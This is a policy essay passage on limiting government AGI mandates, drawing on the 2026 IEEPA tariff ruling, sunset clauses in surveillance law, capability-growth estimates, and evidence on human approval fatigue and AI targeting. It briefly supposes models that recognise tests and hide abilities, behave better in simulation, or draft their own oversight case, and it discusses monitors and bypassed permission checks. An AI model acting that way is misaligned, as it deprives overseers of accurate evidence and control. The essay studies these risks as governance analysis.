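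On February 20, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court held 6–3 in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that a tariff is a tax and that the Constitution gives Congress the power to tax. The government could not identify any law in which the power to "regulate" included the power to tax. When Congress lets presidents set tariffs, it uses words such as "duty" and adds constraints like a maximum rate of 15 or 50 percent, a 150-day limit, or a required investigation. No earlier president had used IEEPA for tariffs in the half century since Congress passed it.

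IEEPA already listed the permitted means, but this did not prevent the dispute. Justice Elena Kagan counted nine verbs and eleven objects in the list, which combine into 99 permitted actions, and the case was about one of those combinations.

The justices disagreed about the clear-statement rule. Only Roberts, Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett joined the part of the opinion that required "clear congressional authorization" for such a large power. Kagan, Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson thought that ordinary methods of reading a law were enough to reject the tariffs. The court had applied the stricter rule in earlier cases, but the rule did not have a majority in this one.

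Gorsuch's argument is the most useful for AI systems because much of it concerns people who act on someone else's behalf. In 1827, an English court held that an agent with power to act generally in a man's name still couldn't accept debts for him, because the authorizing document didn't expressly grant that power. In 1841, another court held that the manager of a mine couldn't borrow on the owner's credit without express authority, even in a sudden emergency. Gorsuch also cites a judge who wrote in 1765 that the law should be "clear in proportion as the power is exorbitant." Armesto and Kolb's threshold applies much the same principle, since it can require more certainty about authority as an action becomes more severe.

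Barrett would accept less explicit signs of permission than Gorsuch would. In an earlier case she imagined a parent who hands a babysitter a credit card and tells her to make sure the kids have fun. The babysitter takes them to an amusement park for two days. Barrett thinks common sense probably rules out the trip, while Gorsuch thinks the babysitter needs clear permission because she is acting for the parents. Barrett's approach works well between people who share a sense of what parents expect. It is riskier for an AGI system, which might misunderstand such expectations or find clever reasons why an action fits them.

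In dissent, Justice Brett Kavanaugh argued that IEEPA's words were clear enough to cover tariffs, and that the stricter rule shouldn't apply to foreign affairs at all. He reasoned that Congress often writes such laws broadly so that presidents can respond to threats it can't predict. He also objected that the law plainly allows import bans, which are more drastic than tariffs. The majority replied that a tariff is a different kind of power, not a milder version of a ban. Similarly, the network mandate lets the system cut a laptop off completely but not read the private messages on it, even though reading them would disrupt the owner's work less.

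Kavanaugh's point about foreign affairs is a bigger problem for an AGI mandate, because national defense is the sort of task he had in mind. Roberts answered that the Constitution gives Congress alone the power to impose tariffs in peacetime, even though tariffs affect foreign affairs. That answer may not carry over to national defense, where the president has some constitutional powers. Roberts also refused to make an exception for emergency laws, because emergencies can be a pretext for taking power from Congress. He noted that dozens of IEEPA emergencies are still in force, including one declared over four decades ago. But only two other justices joined this part of his opinion. A legislature that wants courts to read an AGI mandate narrowly should therefore write the clear-statement rule into the mandate.

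The narrow reading is also preferable in practice because its mistakes are easier to correct. If a court reads a statute too narrowly, the president can ask Congress for more power, but if it reads the statute too broadly, the president can veto a law that would take the power back, as Gorsuch pointed out.

### A year of tariffs

The court ruled only after the government had been using the power for about a year, and its ruling removed the legal basis for many of the tariffs imposed in that time, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss' memo *Supreme Court Holds That IEEPA Does Not Authorize Tariffs*. Lower courts had ruled against the government in 2025 but put their decisions on hold (Congressional Research Service, 2026), so the government kept collecting the tariffs during the appeal (SCOTUSblog, *Supreme Court strikes down tariffs*, 2026).

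The total came to more than $130 billion, according to *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, a summary by the advocacy group Leadership Now Project. The justices left the question of whether importers would get refunds to a lower court, according to Reed Smith's *SCOTUS strikes down IEEPA tariffs, leaves refund question open*. The Leadership Now Project also reported that the administration imposed replacement tariffs under another law, Section 122, within hours. That law caps the rate at 15 percent and the duration at 150 days, so the ruling did move the president from an unlimited power to a limited one.

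A year's delay would be much worse with a system that can send ten thousand commands in a night, and a refund can't restore a wiped disk. The system would have to apply the clear-statement rule before it acted. It would also need a list of the powers that count as major, or it would be deciding for itself which ones do. In the bounded mandate, this is the list of means that need fresh approval.

### Does a tight mandate waste a general system?

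A government would want an AGI system largely because the system can find solutions that people miss. If the mandate allows only five familiar methods, the government may end up with an expensive version of ordinary security software. Armesto and Kolb call this mistake "overclosure", meaning that the envelope is narrower than the policy and the risk require. Such an agent asks a person about trivial steps that it could easily undo. Tight limits can also help intruders, who can infect 300 machines if they learn that the system may cut off only 200.

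A mandate can partly limit a system that chooses its own means by setting strict limits on its effects and loose ones on its methods. It could allow any method that stays on the agencies' own machines, exposes no private data and makes only changes that an engineer could undo within four hours. The system would then be free to try new methods where mistakes are easy to undo. The condition about private data has to be separate because nobody can undo having read a message.

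The more ambitious reply is that scope can widen as the system proves trustworthy. It could begin by only recommending cutoffs, then carry out a few, and later carry out more without asking. O'Keefe's suggestion that Congress approve a small deployment before a larger one follows the same logic.

Armesto and Kolb propose tests for a related decision: when to let an agent turn a repeated routine into built-in behavior. The routine must be common, its written terms must be stable, and the agent's record of following them must be good enough to rule out luck. People must be able to monitor the routine and to reverse or contain foreseeable failures. The set of permitted actions must also stay much the same when someone rewords the terms. If one hundred actions are permitted under at least one of two wordings, but only eighty under both, the stability score is 80/100, or 0.8. A mandate with a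 low score is too ambiguous to widen safely.

These would be sensible tests for widening a mandate too, but the system could pass them much sooner for some powers than for others. To be 95 percent confident that the system oversteps in fewer than one case in a thousand, officials would need to check about 3,000 similar cases and find no violations. A large government might reach that number of laptop cutoffs in a few years, but it would need a thousand years to reach it for break-ins to foreign servers if it carried out three a year.

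Simulations could supply more cases, but a model that can tell a test from real use may behave better in the simulation. A clean record with laptops also isn't much evidence of how the model will behave with foreign servers. Earned trust is therefore a good reason to widen scope for common actions that are easy to undo, but not to stop requiring consent for rare and severe ones.

The record also applies only to the model that produced it. If the supplier replaces the model every few months, officials would have to restart the count each time, and even the count for laptop cutoffs might never reach 3,000.

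## Do expiry dates and renewal votes keep a mandate in check?

The bounded mandate for the network-defense system runs until June 30, after which the government must stop using the system or get approval again. This is a sunset clause, a term that ends an authorization on a fixed date unless someone renews it. Because the power ends if the legislature does nothing, its supporters must assemble a majority to keep it, whereas without the clause its opponents would have to assemble one to end it.

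In the United States, the president's veto makes the difference between repeal and expiry larger. Presidents usually veto bills that take power away from them, so opponents often need two-thirds of both houses to repeal a power. They need far fewer votes to let one expire, because there is no bill for the president to veto. If half the House refuses to renew the power, it ends. In the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes to proceed, 41 senators are enough to block renewal.

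Lauenroth (2025), in *The Critical Nature of Sunset Provisions in National Security Legislation*, considers what would have happened if the 2002 Iraq war authorization had included a sunset clause. In 2021 the House voted 268 to 161 to repeal the authorization, but the Senate never voted, so it remained in force. If it had been about to expire, the 161 members who opposed repeal would have been too few to renew it, and it would have ended whatever the Senate or the president wanted. In 2020 both houses had voted to stop President Trump from fighting Iran without their approval, but he vetoed the resolution and Congress couldn't override him. If the authorization had been about to expire then, Congress could have renewed it with a clause excluding Iran. Because a president can't veto part of a bill, Trump would have had to accept the exclusion or lose the whole authorization.

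These replays assume that members would have voted the same way if their votes had counted differently. In 2021 voting for repeal carried little political risk, because the law was mostly dormant and President Biden wanted it gone. Lauenroth thinks that if the 2001 authorization had been due to expire in 2014, as the campaign against ISIS began, letting it lapse might have been "politically disastrous". He expects this pressure would have made Congress write a better law. But a president could use the same pressure to demand renewal without changes, and blame Congress for any attack that followed a refusal.

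### Emergencies that presidents renew

The National Emergencies Act of 1976 leaves it to opponents of an emergency to end it. A president can declare an emergency alone, which activates special powers in other laws, including the law Trump used for his tariffs. Congress could originally end an emergency by a majority vote of both houses, without the president's signature. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court ruled that Congress can't take back power this way and must pass an ordinary law, which the president can veto. Since then, Congress has needed two-thirds of both houses to end an emergency against the president's wishes.

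In February 2019, President Trump declared an emergency to pay for a wall on the Mexican border. The House voted 245 to 182 to end the emergency, and the Senate agreed, 59 to 41. Trump vetoed the resolution, and the House's attempt to override him fell 38 votes short. Congress ended the COVID-19 emergency early, in April 2023, but only because President Biden signed the resolution to end it.

The act's yearly expiry date has done little to end emergencies. Each one ends after a year unless the president renews it, but to do so the president only has to send Congress a notice and publish it. The president therefore decides whether to keep the power. More than forty emergencies have been in force at a time in recent years. The oldest, which President Carter declared in November 1979 over the hostages in Tehran, was still in force when the Supreme Court ruled on the tariffs more than 46 years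 later. The age of these emergencies doesn't prove abuse, since many are the legal basis for sanctions that Congress broadly supports.

### Three views of sunset clauses

Legal scholars disagree about whether sunset clauses help, even when a legislature votes on renewal. Berman (2013), in *The Paradox of Counterterrorism Sunset Provisions*, argues that these clauses make matters worse. Lawmakers who worry about a harsh security law are more willing to pass it if they think they can correct it later. But when the law is due to expire, the world has changed less than they assumed and the president still dominates counterterrorism policy, so Congress renews the law and makes a mistake from a crisis permanent.

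*Lasting Legislation* (Kysar 2011) is mainly about taxes. Kysar starts from the fact that Congress makes its own procedural rules and can avoid them whenever political pressure is strong enough. She doubts that sunset clauses give lawmakers better information, and thinks lawmakers will rarely know how long a law should last or which parts should expire. She also argues that each renewal gives interest groups another reason to pay for access and makes it harder for everyone else to plan. She recommends that Congress normally pass laws without expiry dates. But she accepts that her objections are weaker for emergency and experimental laws, and an AGI mandate would be experimental.

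Lauenroth defends sunset clauses, arguing that they force a timid Congress to take a position, let a simple majority add restrictions, and give the executive a reason to use a power carefully and explain how it was used. He disputes the charge that temporary laws encourage overreach. Congress tends to pass both harsh laws and temporary laws in a crisis, he argues, so the two would appear together even if the expiry dates had no effect on the votes. He accepts that deadlock might end a useful power, but regards this as an ordinary risk of democracy.

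All three could be partly right, since Congress can gain leverage from a deadline and then fail to use it. The best available tests are two American surveillance laws that have come up for renewal many times.

### The Patriot Act

Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act six weeks after the September 11 attacks and set many of its new surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005. The votes were 357 to 66 in the House and 98 to 1 in the Senate. With margins this wide, the law would probably have passed without expiry dates, which counts slightly against Berman's first claim. Still, some members may have voted for the law because of the dates.

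The first renewal fits her second claim much better. According to *The Virtue of Sunsets?* (Lynch, 2017), Congress passed two short extensions and then, in 2006, made all but three of the expiring provisions permanent. Caroline Lynch, who handled these laws for ten years as a lawyer for the House Judiciary Committee and doesn't much like sunset clauses, describes the later renewals of the remaining three as a series of missed or nearly missed deadlines. In 2011, House members voted at least seven times on extending them. The last bill passed at 7:56 p.m., about four hours before the provisions were due to expire, and a machine signed it because President Obama was abroad.

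The 2015 renewal is the best evidence for Lauenroth's view. Two years earlier, the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden had revealed that the agency was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk under one of the three provisions, Section 215. After ten days of failed votes in the Senate, all three provisions expired. Two days later, Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which ended the bulk program. Lynch thinks that without the deadline, the argument would have continued and the program might have survived.

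Congress renewed Section 215 several times while the surveillance program was secret. Snowden's leak then gave the public the facts, and the next deadline forced members to decide. Without the leak, that deadline would probably have led to another routine renewal. This supports Kysar's doubts about information, though she blames interest groups more than secrecy.

### Section 702 before 2026

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) is closer to an AGI mandate, because it is a standing authorization with two expiry dates. It lets American agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad through US communications companies. Congress enacted it in 2008 and has always set a date for it to expire. Officials must also certify their procedures for choosing targets and for handling and searching the data. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which works mostly in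 secret, can approve these procedures for up to a year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026).

The agencies choose individual targets themselves, without the court's approval. The intelligence director's office estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). When an American writes to a target, the message goes into the same database as the target's other messages, and the FBI can search that database for Americans' messages without a warrant.

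Congress renewed the law in 2012 without major changes. It added some privacy protections in the next renewal, and in 2024 it wrote into law the FBI's internal approval rules for searches. Members of both parties have asked for a warrant requirement for almost two decades without success.

The FBI's own figures offer some support for Lauenroth. It made 119,383 searches for Americans' data in 2022, 5,518 in 2024 and 7,413 in 2025. The FBI may have restrained itself because the 2024 deadline was approaching, although it was also under pressure from the court and the press. The later figures may also be too low. In March 2026 the court objected to search filters that let analysts reach Americans' messages without the required approval and records, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*. If analysts kept no record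 of those searches, the published totals probably omit some.

### The 2026 lapse

The two-year renewal of 2024 was due to end on April 20, 2026. Trump wanted an 18-month extension with no changes. In the early hours of April 17, House leaders tried to pass a five-year extension and then the 18-month one. About 20 Republicans joined most Democrats to block them, and Congress settled for an extension to April 30, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate extends surveillance powers until April 30 after longer renewal collapsed* (2026).

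On April 29 the House passed a three-year renewal, 235 to 191. The bill would have required FBI lawyers to approve searches for Americans' data, but not a warrant. Deliberate misuse could have led to five years in prison. To win votes, Speaker Mike Johnson had attached a ban on a government digital currency, though no such currency existed. The Senate leader had already said the ban was unacceptable, according to KIOS's *House extends a controversial spy tool, but Senate path is unclear* (2026). Congress passed a second short extension the next day.

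Then Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing official with no background in national security, as acting director of national intelligence. Democrats objected to his inexperience and his mortgage-fraud allegations against some of Trump's opponents, and stopped supporting renewal, according to CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring*. On June 11 the House rejected another short extension, 198 to 218, and the law lapsed the next day.

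Collection barely changed after the authority lapsed, because a clause in the 2008 law keeps existing orders in force until they expire, and the court had approved another year on March 17. By the usual calculation, the agencies can continue until March 17, 2027, nine months after their authority ended. According to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*, Clayton, who became intelligence director in July, testified in November that the lapse hadn't caused a substantial decline in collection.

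The lapse confirms the part of Lauenroth's argument about how expiry works. A House majority ended a power that the president wanted, without having to override a veto. The lapse also gave the opposition some influence over who would run the program, since Democrats treated Pulte's appointment as a reason to refuse renewal. Clayton replaced Pulte within seven weeks, though it's unclear how much the lapse contributed.

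Lauenroth also expects a deadline to produce a better law, but by mid-November 2026 it had not produced any law. Each side was withholding renewal to win something else. Trump demanded an extension without conditions in the spring, but in the fall he said he opposed one unless his elections bill came with it. Berman's prediction of easy renewal was wrong this time, but the searches she would worry about have so far continued under the old rules.

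### When the renewing body has lost its independence

A sunset clause works only if the people voting on renewal can safely say no. In an emergency, the early Roman Republic could appoint a dictator with sweeping powers for at most six months. A consul usually named him at the Senate's request, and he was supposed to step down once he had finished the task. Many dictators left early, according to Roman historians, who wrote long afterward and probably embellished some of the stories.

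The dictator's fixed term worked while the Senate and the other officeholders had authority of their own. In 82 BC, after his army had captured Rome, Sulla had an assembly make him dictator with no fixed end. He eventually gave up the office, but by his own choice. Julius Caesar accepted a ten-year dictatorship in 46 BC and one for life two years later, from a Senate he had filled with his supporters. The institutions that could have refused him still existed, but their members no longer dared or wanted to.

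Germany's Enabling Act of March 1933 let Hitler's cabinet make laws without parliament. It was set to expire after four years and had a scope limit that protected the two houses of parliament as institutions. The Reichstag approved it by 444 votes to 94, with stormtroopers in the building and the Communist deputies under arrest or in hiding. By mid-July the Nazis were the only legal party, and early in 1934 the government abolished the upper house. The Reichstag that renewed the act in 1937 and 1939 had no opposition members. In 1943 Hitler extended it by decree.

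Hitler's government took less than four months to destroy the independence of the body that was supposed to review its powers after four years. Sulla and Hitler could both use violence, so a shorter term probably wouldn't have stopped either. For a government that still has working institutions, the cases suggest that the term should be much shorter than the time the holder would need to capture the renewing body, and that the mandate should give the holder no power over that body.

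The second precaution is easy to overlook with an AGI system. A mandate to "run this agency" let the housing-benefits system draft the agency's answers to its oversight committee. If that committee also votes on renewing the mandate, the system is writing part of the case for its own renewal. A system that investigates legislators, manages their communications or administers elections could influence them far more, even if nobody built it to do so.

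### How much can change in a year?

Most sunset clauses assume that the power itself will stay roughly the same until the next vote. AI systems improve too quickly for that. One common measure is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model can complete half the time. If that length doubles at a steady rate, its growth during a mandate is:

growth = 2^(length of mandate ÷ doubling time)

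With a doubling time of four months, the length of the jobs a system can handle rises eightfold over a one-year mandate and 64-fold over a two-year mandate. If, on the day of the vote, a system can handle jobs that take a person one working day, it could handle jobs that take eight working days after a year and about three months after two years.

The four-month figure comes from several estimates. Anthropic gave "roughly every four months" in *When AI builds itself* in June 2026. A month earlier, the UK AI Security Institute had put the doubling time at 4.2 months for tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time. METR, an organization that measures AI capabilities and whose task tests underlie much of this work, gave 89 days for the period since 2024 in its January 2026 *Time Horizon 1.1*, but about seven months for the longer period from 2019 to 2025. Small differences in the rate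 matter a great deal:

| Doubling time | Growth in six months | Growth in one year | Growth in two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 4 times | 17 times | 295 times |
| Four months | 2.8 times | 8 times | 64 times |
| Seven months | 1.8 times | 3.3 times | 11 times |

Progress could slow, and METR considers its own measurements unreliable above 16 hours because it has too few tasks that long. The tasks also come mostly from software and similar work, so the trend may not hold for diplomacy or running a ministry. A system that can work eight times as long on its own isn't necessarily eight times as dangerous, since it might only finish the same permitted jobs with less help.

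Even so, in the slowest row of the table, legislators who approved a two-year mandate would be approving a system that could later handle tasks 11 times as long as any they had seen it do. Congress chose two years for Section 702 in 2024, when the main uncertainty was how people at the FBI would behave. For an AGI mandate, a term of six months to a year seems more reasonable, at least until progress slows.

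Short terms also have drawbacks. Lynch complains that every renewal takes up lawmakers' time and forces the agencies to prepare for a shutdown. A legislature that had to renew fifty AGI mandates every six months would hold a hundred votes a year, and members would soon approve most mandates without reading them.

### Renewal by date or by event

A government could instead require renewal whenever the system changes. The trigger might be a new model, a new tool, or a test result showing that the system can do something it couldn't do before. Reviews would then happen when the risk is likely to have changed. A sudden improvement in February would lead to a vote before June, and no vote would be needed for a system that hadn't changed in a year.

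An expiry triggered by an event, such as the system gaining a new ability, is easier to dispute than one set for a fixed date. The agency that uses the system will often be the first to notice a new ability, and it has a reason not to report it. A supplier could split one large improvement into ten small updates, each too minor to count. A model that recognizes tests could hide an ability until after the vote. Even an honest agency may not know about an ability that nobody has thought to test.

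If the trigger for a review is "any new model", it is simple to check, since the supplier knows when it has delivered one, but every trivial replacement would cause a review. "Any important new ability" avoids that, but someone has to decide what is important. A workable rule could have people outside the agency test every new model, and require a fresh vote only if they find that the system has passed a limit written into the mandate. The limits should measure change from the model that the legislature originally approved, because otherwise ten small updates could add up to a large change without any one of them passing the limit.

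A mandate would be safest with both a fixed end date and a trigger, ending at whichever comes first. The trigger can end the mandate early if circumstances change before the date, and the date still ends it if the trigger's tests miss a change.

A trigger can leave some powers in place. When the Section 702 orders run out, the government can still ask the court for individual surveillance orders, but it must show probable cause that each target is a foreign power or its agent. Expiry would replace a standing authorization with something close to per-action consent. An AGI mandate could be written to do the same. If the supplier delivered a new model in February, the network-defense system could keep recommending cutoffs but ask an official to approve each one until the review was over. The government would keep some protection against intruders and still have a good reason to finish the review.

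### Who votes, and what they know

Whether a sunset clause works depends heavily on who decides on renewal. Under the National Emergencies Act, the president decides, so the expiry date has little effect. Under Section 702, Congress renews the law and a court approves the yearly certification. The court is independent, but in March 2026 it found problems with the FBI's searches and still approved another year. Judges can usefully order fixes while a program continues, but they are less likely than a legislature to ask whether the program should exist.

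An expiry date can also determine which legislators vote on renewal. Sledge (2026) reports in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* that in November 2026, two senior Democrats on the intelligence committees were trying to renew Section 702 before the newly elected Congress took office. One of them, Representative Jim Himes, warned administration officials that the next Congress would pass "a very different 702". An expiry date a few months after an election lets the new members decide, unless the sitting legislature renews the mandate first.

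A renewal vote is a much weaker check on a mandate when the renewal is part of a larger bill. Senator Mark Warner, a senior Democrat, said that attaching Section 702 to a larger bill was the only way to renew it that year. Civil liberties groups objected to using the annual defense bill because members who wanted a warrant requirement would have to vote against the whole defense budget to get it. This illustrates Kysar's point about Congress avoiding its own rules. A sunset clause can require a new law, but it can't easily stop a future Congress from putting the renewal in a long bill where it gets little attention.

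Members of Congress also need evidence, and the government controls most of it. By law, officials had until September 13, 2026, to release the court's March ruling or a summary of its legal conclusions. They still hadn't done so by October 27, according to IBTimes UK, while they were asking Congress to renew the program. Senators Ron Wyden and Adam Schiff accused them of trying to win the vote while keeping Congress and the public uninformed. A government fact sheet issued eight days after the ruling put the FBI's compliance rate in searches for Americans' data at 98.9 percent and left out the court's findings.

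Lynch admits that an approaching deadline makes the committees hold hearings and teach members a technical subject that most would otherwise ignore. Kysar is therefore probably too pessimistic about surveillance laws, although the executive selects much of the information that a deadline produces. An AGI mandate could require an independent report on what the system did, what it can now do, and how often it broke its limits, and bar renewal until the legislature has had the report for a month. A later legislature could repeal that rule, but it would have to do so openly.

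### Work that continues after the deadline

A clause that protects existing work can delay the effect of a sunset clause for months or years. The expiring powers under Section 215 of the Patriot Act stayed in effect for any investigation that had begun before June 1, 2015. Wittes (2014), in *On the Oddity of the Patriot Act Sunset Provisions*, pointed out that some counterterrorism investigations last for many years. The government had justified its bulk collection of phone records on the theory that everyone's records were relevant to such investigations, so one old case might have supported the program long after the deadline. He thought this strengthened the government's bargaining position, because it could wait for a better offer.

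The same kind of clause can also help opponents of renewal. Demand Progress, a group that campaigns for surveillance reform, argued before the April 2026 deadline that officials were using the threat of a shutdown to make Congress give up its demands. Once members knew that collection would continue after a lapse, they feared a lapse much less, and more of them were willing to risk voting no. Representative Keith Self, one of the 19 Republicans who opposed the June extension, cited the continuing orders as a reason not to panic.

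A protective clause therefore makes delay easier for everyone to accept. The executive keeps its power for a while, and opponents can refuse without being blamed for a disaster. Whether this leads to reform depends on which side minds the delay more, and through the fall of 2026 neither side minded it enough to settle.

Such a delay would be riskier with AGI. The Section 702 orders outlast the law by 278 days. If the length of tasks AI could handle doubled every four months, by the end of the same grace period a system could handle tasks nearly five times as long as when its mandate expired. A clause protecting "operations begun before June 30" would be worse, because an AGI system could open ten thousand operations on June 29 and keep them running. A safer clause would protect only specified kinds of work and end on its own fixed date.

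Contractors need clear terms as well. Some lawmakers feared that communications companies would stop cooperating once Section 702 lapsed. Warner said that two major companies had threatened to do so in 2024. For existing orders, the 2008 law keeps both the companies' obligations and their protection from lawsuits in force after a lapse. In 2008, the court made Yahoo comply with an order issued under an earlier law that had lapsed. According to LAist, a company that refuses risks a fine of $250,000 a day. A mandate for an AGI system should also specify when a contractor must stop, since the company could otherwise be penalized for switching the system off or sued for leaving it on.

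### Winding down

Stopping everything at midnight could be dangerous. Lynch notes that an intelligence program can't just be switched off, and the agencies had to shut one down in 2008 and again in 2015. Intruders who knew that the network-defense system would shut down on June 30 could wait until July 1 to attack. If the system had isolated forty infected printers that evening, somebody would have to decide whether to reconnect them.

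The mandate should settle these questions before the date arrives, when nobody is under pressure. For the network-defense system, the renewal terms might look like this, again with numbers chosen only for illustration:

| Question | Term |
|---|---|
| Who renews? | The legislature, by a recorded vote on this mandate alone |
| On what evidence? | An independent report that members have had for at least 30 days |
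| What if the model changes? | The system asks before each cutoff until outside testers report; if it has passed a listed limit, the legislature votes again |
| Can the legislature extend it briefly? | Once, for no more than 14 days |
| What may continue after June 30? | Existing blocks and cutoffs, for up to 30 days, under human control |
| What must stop at once? | New cutoffs, new decoys, new copies of the system and any work outside the agencies' networks |
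| What happens to the data? | Staff delete it within 60 days unless a court orders them to keep it |
| What may the contractor do? | Help with the handover, with legal protection, for the same 30 days |

The table has a row on data because ending the power to collect data doesn't end the power to use it. After Section 702 lapsed, the agencies could still search everything they had already gathered.

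These terms would need technical enforcement, such as credentials that stop working on the expiry date. Even then, the government could replace the mandate with something else. In June 2026, two Republican committee chairs urged the secretary of state to have the intelligence agencies draft an executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap left by the lapsed surveillance law. If a legislature let an AGI mandate expire, the president could likewise approve alone what the legislature had declined to renew. To prevent that, the law would have to forbid the government from using the system without a current mandate, as O'Keefe's proposed ban would for the functions on his list. The legislature would have to set an expiry date only for the permission, not for the ban.

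## Can people approve individual actions at an AGI's speed and volume?

Even under a narrow mandate that expires within months, an AGI may take thousands of actions a day that no person has reviewed. Per-action consent would have a person review each one, provided the government can find enough reviewers and they read what they approve.

### How many officials would it take?

The best available figure for scale comes from Anthropic, which had about 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any one time in August 2026, according to CNA's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Suppose a national AGI operation runs the same number, each agent takes 100 consequential actions a day, and two officials must approve each action and spend two minutes on it. The last three figures are assumptions.

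- 30,000 agents × 100 actions = 3 million actions a day
- 3 million actions × 2 officials × 2 minutes = 12 million minutes, or 200,000 hours
- 200,000 hours ÷ 8 hours per official = 25,000 full-time officials

If the system refers only one action in 10,000, the officials get 300 requests a day. That is 20 hours of work, enough for about three people. Two minutes is very little time to judge a break-in to a foreign server, though, and the total rises quickly when each decision takes longer:

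| Share of actions referred | Requests a day | Officials at two minutes each | At ten minutes | At two hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3,000,000 | 25,000 | 125,000 | 1,500,000 |
| One in 100 | 30,000 | 250 | 1,250 | 15,000 |
| One in 10,000 | 300 | 3 | 13 | 150 |

Agents also work at night. Keeping two approvers on duty at all times takes 336 hours of work a week, so the government needs at least nine people working 40-hour weeks, even when there is nothing to approve.

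The figure of 100 consequential actions per agent per day is a plausible guess. Anthropic's monitors analyzed more than a billion agent decisions in August, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, or roughly 1,100 per agent per day. The estimate therefore treats about one decision in eleven as consequential. Agents running a ministry might make fewer consequential decisions or many more.

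Anthropic doesn't try to have people approve each of its agents' actions. An automated monitor checks every action before it happens and blocked about one in 47,000, or nearly 700 a day. A second system reads the transcripts after the agents have acted. It flags about 100,000 a week for more automated review and sends about 50 cases to humans, Mint reported. By June, even ordinary human code review had become the constraint on Anthropic's engineering, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

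### Approval becomes a habit

Hiring 25,000 officials would not be enough if they stopped reading the requests they were approving. Some of the best evidence on this problem comes from Claude Code, an Anthropic product that writes software and runs commands on a user's computer. In its original mode, it asks permission before many commands, and users approve 97 percent of those requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

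That rate alone is weak evidence, because most commands are harmless. The company therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, it replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 percent when it appeared after 50 or more requests. An official who spends two minutes on each request would reach 50 requests in an hour and 40 minutes.

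Joint consent adds only limited protection. If two approvers each catch 13.6 percent of dangerous commands and their mistakes are unrelated, at least one will refuse about 25 percent of those commands. If each catches 5 percent, the figure is about 10 percent. These estimates are probably optimistic, since each approver may be less careful when they believe the other is checking.

Anthropic also tested an automated classifier, which blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The testers caught only six commands that it missed, so both checks together would have blocked 943 commands instead of 937. Anthropic was arguing for a product change, and its testers were working on a practice project with nothing of their own at stake. A senior official deciding on a cyberattack would surely pay more attention, at least to the first few requests.

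Wrong automated suggestions mislead experienced reviewers too, though less often than inexperienced ones. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists mammograms with a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists rated 82 percent correctly when the suggestion was right and 46 percent when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80 and 20 percent correctly.

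Claude Code's users also found ways to avoid approval requests. By June 2026, nearly half of the active users of its command-line version had written a rule that approved some commands in advance. Most of those rules covered tools that can run almost any program, so they were about as broad as permission for everything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the permission checks switched off. These users had replaced per-action consent with a standing authorization, and a ministry's staff could easily do the same.

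People are more demanding when they see a whole plan. Users rejected 39 percent of the plans that Claude presented, against 3 percent of individual requests. Some of those rejections must have been about taste, such as a preference for a different design, so the difference doesn't measure how well people notice danger, but it does suggest that they engage more when they have something substantive to judge. Users also seem to change how they supervise as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that experienced users approve actions automatically more often than beginners do, but also interrupt the agent more often.

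### Approving targets in the Iran war

In military targeting, trained people approve lethal actions at a high pace. The United States and Israel began a war against Iran on February 28, 2026. They struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month, according to O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. The first day's rate was one target every 86 seconds or less. Former officials told O'Connor in November that the AI-supported systems had largely worked as programmed, and that the people behind them might have been unable to keep up.

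Much of the work ran through the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence from many sources and helps officers choose and process targets. Staff used to spend hours preparing a list of proposed targets. Before the attack on Iran, Maven condensed much of that work into several minutes, officials involved in a Pentagon inquiry told the Los Angeles Times (*Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school*, 2026).

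The inquiry concerned two American missiles that hit an elementary school in the town of Minab on the first day, killing more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The military's records still listed the site as a naval facility. The target went through a multi-stage review, which traditionally includes analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders. Some staff expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence, though it is unclear why. Hegseth had also cut the command's civilian-protection team from ten people to one, and nobody from that team reviewed the site.

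CNN reported a different account of the warnings, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. Two sources said the targeting systems did mark some records as outdated, and senior commanders approved some of those strikes anyway for "expediency". Both accounts could be true if some staff trusted the software to warn them while their superiors overrode the warnings it gave. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* adds that an analyst had noticed the changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a tool that wasn't linked to the official target database. Approvers who relied on that database wouldn't have seen the note no matter how long they looked.

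Palantir told the Los Angeles Times that it isn't responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) reports that former military officials had already blamed people, not AI, for the strike. The officials may well be right about the bad record, but approval exists to catch bad records, and the rush left less time to do that.

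GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) describes an Army artillery targeter who developed the same habit as the Claude Code testers. He was skeptical at first but found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as possible targets appeared. Maven's capacity rose from about 1,000 targets a day to 5,000 after the military added language models. That is one every 17 seconds, although many people share the work and most processed targets are never bombed.

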